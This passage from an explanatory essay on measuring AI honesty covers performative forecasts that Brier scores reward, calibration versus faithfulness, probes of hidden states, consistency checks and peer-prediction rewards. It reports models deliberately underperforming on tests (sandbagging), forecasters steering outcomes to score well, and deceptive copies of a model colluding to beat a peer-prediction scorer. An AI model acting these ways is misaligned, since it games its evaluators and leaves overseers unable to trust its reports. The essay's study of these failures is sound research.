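The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast slightly overstates the risk, but it makes a run almost certain, whereas an honest forecast of 10% would have kept the risk low. Even an AI restricted to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, because both have the same expected score.

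The general reason is that outcomes are easier to predict when they are more certain. The expected Brier penalty is (q − f)² + f(1 − f), where q is the announced probability and f is the actual probability after the announcement. Starting from an honest forecast, a small lie barely changes the first term, because the error is squared. But it changes the second term in proportion to its effect on f, so some small lie usually improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest for any smooth, strictly proper score. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

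For a yes-or-no event, a different score can make the best report as close to honest as a designer wants, provided the forecast has limited influence on the event. The report's error is at most the strength of that influence times the slope of the score's convex curve, divided by the curve's curvature, so the curve needs to bend sharply relative to its slope. This isn't possible for forecasts with more than two outcomes. Even for yes-or-no events, the model still has an incentive to steer what happens, because some honest forecasts score better than others.

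*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that don't. Another approach is to train the forecaster without rewarding it for its influence on the outcome. After each forecast, the training adjusts the model to match what happened, as if the forecast could not have affected it. If this process converges, the resulting forecast is honest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also lead to forecasts that are honest or close to it. In the bank example, however, a forecast of 90% still counts as honest, so someone has to decide which of the honest forecasts to publish.

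## Whether calibrated reports are honest, and what to do where answers cannot be checked

The bank forecast counts as honest if it comes true at the announced rate, whatever the forecaster believed or wanted. For language models, "honest" can mean at least three things, and a report can be honest in any one of these senses without being honest in the others.

Honesty can mean calibration, as in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), where a model is honest if its confidence matches its ability, usually measured by how often it is right. It can also mean faithfulness, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes as agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, whether or not its answers are right. In everyday speech, honesty depends on intent, so a person who turns out to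 be wrong is still honest if they weren't trying to mislead.

The table shows four hypothetical models.

| What the model does | Matches its accuracy | Matches its internal estimate | No intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correctly estimates 90% for half its answers and 50% for the rest, but says 70% every time to hide the weak ones | Yes | No | No |
| It picks answers it thinks are certainly wrong and reports 0%, but it misunderstands the subject and a fifth are right | No | Yes | No |
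| It says 95% out of habit, while its internal estimates and its accuracy are both 60% | No | No | Yes |
| It picks wrong answers on purpose and reports 0% | Yes | Yes | No |

A user who wants to know which answers to trust mainly needs the model to be calibrated. Someone testing whether a model is dangerous should worry most about the case in the bottom row, where the model hides what it can do even though its confidence reports are perfectly calibrated.

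### Failing on purpose

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberately suppressing an ability during a test. A badly weighted reward can lead a model to make deliberate errors that the reward's designers didn't intend, but a sandbagging model has some reason to look weak.

Scores for confidence can't detect when a model gives wrong answers on purpose, and they may even improve when it does. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If it tries on all of them and reports 90%, its expected Brier score is 0.09. If it deliberately answers 50 of them wrong and reports 0% for those, its expected score improves to 0.045, although its expected accuracy falls from 90% to 45%. Its reports are calibrated in both cases. The scoring rule assesses only the model's confidence in the answer it gave, so it doesn't penalize the model for withholding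 a better one.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two relevant experiments. In one, researchers prompted a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. It did, though it readily answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the questions right. It scored lower than it did without that condition, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers supplied the instruction or the motive, so these experiments show that models can deliberately underperform, but not how often they do it unprompted.

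Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice questions to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance, so a much lower score suggests that they recognise the right answers and avoid them. On 100 questions with four options, a guesser would get 10 or fewer right less than once in a thousand times. But when told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* tended to favour certain option positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The test would also miss a model that aimed for a believable score above chance, such as 50%.

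### Whether a score reaches the model's own estimate

In principle, training on a proper score could make reports more faithful as well as better calibrated. The Brier score improves when reports separate stronger answers from weaker ones, so training favours reports that use any evidence of error inside the model.

The results of *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) fit this optimistic view. Training a model to state calibrated confidence cut its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Reporting 35.8% confidence every time would have given a worse Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model could tell its better answers from its worse ones. The researchers think the model already had this signal and training mainly improved how well it put the signal into words.

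Sceptics can reply that training only teaches a model to report numbers that score well. Good calibration doesn't require self-knowledge, because a model can lower its Brier penalty by learning that answers to questions about obscure singers are usually wrong, without using any information about its own attempt. Li and colleagues' small Llama model, which had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, had a lower calibration error when judging GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o's own reports did.

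The sceptical case is stronger when the stakes are described in a prompt, because a deployed model has nothing to win or lose. The payoff rule is then just another instruction, and models' choices often conflict with their stated confidence, which suggests that many follow the rule poorly.

Both views predict good calibration on questions like those used in training. They differ on whether the report depends on the model's internal state, which researchers can examine directly in open models.

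### Hidden states that predict errors

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared stated confidence with linear probes of hidden states in five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. After the models had answered, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic, and their ECE was lower by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18. The lower ECE is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because Kale fitted the probes to graded answers and gave the models no such help. The higher AUROC is better evidence, because rescaling the stated numbers couldn't produce it.

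Such gaps fit the finding of *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that a model's stated confidence varies almost independently of its internal estimate of accuracy. The researchers also changed the stated confidence by pushing the model's hidden states towards high or low confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 18% to 86%. When they used a probe's accuracy estimate to decide how far to push the hidden states, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

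They also found that asking Qwen2.5-7B for an answer and a confidence rating in the same response made the directions in its hidden states that mark high confidence and high accuracy largely opposite. Asking for confidence separately avoided this problem.

However, a probe that predicts errors doesn't prove that the model knows about them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best method based on the prompt alone, a difference within the noise. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent.

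A probe can also pick up the topic of a question instead of the model's doubt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would give inconsistent answers to a question. In 12 of 24 tests, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common truth probes didn't transfer reliably and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

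*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Early in a model's reasoning, its hidden states added little beyond question difficulty for predicting which questions it would get right, but they could still help separate two answers to the same question. Difficulty is the same for both answers, so the hidden states must contain some information about the particular attempt.

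Faithfulness also assumes that a model has one internal confidence to report. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured internal confidence in three ways and found that the same text's faithfulness depended on which measure was used. In the five small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, ratings from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea". If the measures disagree this much, a model may not have a single internal confidence.

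### Models' knowledge of their own states

A correct self-report may not come from self-examination. A model can truthfully say that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, because developers trained it to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests whether a report depends on the state it describes. The researchers insert a known concept into a model's internal activity and check whether its self-report changes to match. Models sometimes report their states accurately in these tests, but not consistently.

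*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes another requirement, that a model should describe its own state better than an outside model can from the same text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence for this privileged access and finds it mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

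This evidence supports a limited version of the optimistic view. Some models have information about their own errors that they don't report, and training can probably make their stated confidence reflect more of it. But we can't tell from a good score how much of that confidence is based on this information and how much on the type of question.

Intent is even harder to establish. If a probe reads 40% while the model's stated confidence is 95%, the gap does not by itself show that the model is lying, because models with no apparent reason to mislead show the same kind of gap.

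### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Scores and bets can be settled only when the outcome is known. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about 2040, and people may never agree on whether an essay's argument is sound. In both cases, a researcher can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

As with de Finetti's tickets, inconsistent probabilities guarantee the model a loss. If a model gives 60% to an event and 55% to its negation, a bettor can sell it both tickets for 115 points and pay out 100, for a guaranteed profit of 15. If the two probabilities added up to 85%, the bettor could make the same profit by buying both tickets from the model.

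Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a measure that works for many kinds of inconsistency. Their imaginary trader replaces the model's probabilities with consistent ones and earns the resulting improvement in the logarithmic score. In the example, the trader gives c to the event and 1 − c to its negation. The profit is

ln(c/0.60) + ln(c/0.45) if the event happens,

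ln((1 − c)/0.40) + ln((1 − c)/0.55) if it doesn't.

Raising c increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal, at c = 52.6%, where the profit is 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation yields about 0.01. The measure is stricter near certainty: probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they yield a profit of 0.057.

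By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 52% on questions based on news articles. It also often gave different probabilities for two wordings of the same question.

Across all ten kinds of check taken together, less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. One of the most informative checks used conditional probabilities. If an event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 40% chance given the first, the chance of both should be 20%. The negation check was less reliable, and on the news questions, forecasters that did worse on it tended to have better Brier scores. The study covered few forecasters, and part of the overall correlation probably arises because stronger models are both more consistent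 and more accurate.

A model can also easily pass a single consistency check without being consistent overall. A model that gives 50% for every question passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%. Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. This improved results on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. Consistency checks can therefore expose bad probabilities, but passing them doesn't show that a forecast is accurate or honest.

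### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction replaces the answer key with other respondents' answers. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

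The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose either 80% or 40% of a large group believes a claim, and people consider both cases equally likely before they form an opinion. Someone who believes the claim then expects 67% of the group to believe it, while someone who doesn't expects 50%. If everyone else is honest, the expected scores for an answer are as follows.

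| Actual opinion | Score for answering "true" | Score for answering "false" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| The claim is false | −0.19 | 0.11 |

The Bayesian truth serum scores answers without using the correct one. It rewards people for reporting what they believe, so it is aimed more at faithfulness than at calibration. MIT's *bayesian truth serum*, a page about research on the method, lists artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting among the method's applications.

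*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the model's own knowledge. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, and the group consisted of 64 responses from the same 3-billion-parameter model. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers gave similar results.

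The theory behind the serum may not explain this success. Mytsyk and colleagues tried two other peer-prediction rewards under which honest answers are also an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent gains by lying if the others are honest. Neither reduced sycophancy. A third reward did, and like the serum it gives higher scores to rarer answers. The researchers therefore suspect that the bonus for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy. If most responses give in to the user, the bonus favours those that don't.

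*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a different method that also works for long answers. An "expert" model predicts one model's answer, then predicts it again after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's answer earns points if it improves the prediction. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers that scored well. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

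The expert was most useful when it was much weaker than the models it scored. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so right answers tended to score worse with the larger expert. Asking the larger model to judge the answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. Results also varied by subject, with a strong positive correlation across mathematics topics and a negative one for general knowledge.

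### When the peers share mistakes

Peer prediction is least reliable when the peers make the same mistakes, and language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the method may not become more reliable as models improve.

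In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This figure probably overstates how much bias the models share, because forecasters face the same surprises. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

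The truth serum can reward a correct minority only if it is larger than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a group gives the right answer when everyone predicted 25%. The right answer then earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while the popular wrong one earns −0.22. But if 90% share a misconception and everyone predicted 80%, the misconception earns 0.12 and the right answer earns −0.69, so training on that reward would strengthen the misconception.

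Coordination among responses is another problem. If every response reverses its honest answer and predicts the shares accordingly, the group scores as well under the serum as it would by telling the truth. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to stay near honest answers because the model starts there and any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores lower. If all the responses agree and confidently predict that agreement, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. Two of their training runs ended this way.

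Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover one model deceiving alone, not several deceiving together. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive models scored better when they made up at least half the group. Deception was less successful against a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Group deception matters for copies of the same model because they would probably share any tendency to deceive.

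When nobody can check the answers, a tester should first try these methods on similar questions with known answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend this for choosing an expert model, and it makes sense for probes and coherence checks too. A developer can also mix checkable questions in with the others and score the model on the checkable ones. Good scores are evidence about the remaining answers only if the two kinds of question are alike and the model can't tell which ones the developer will check.
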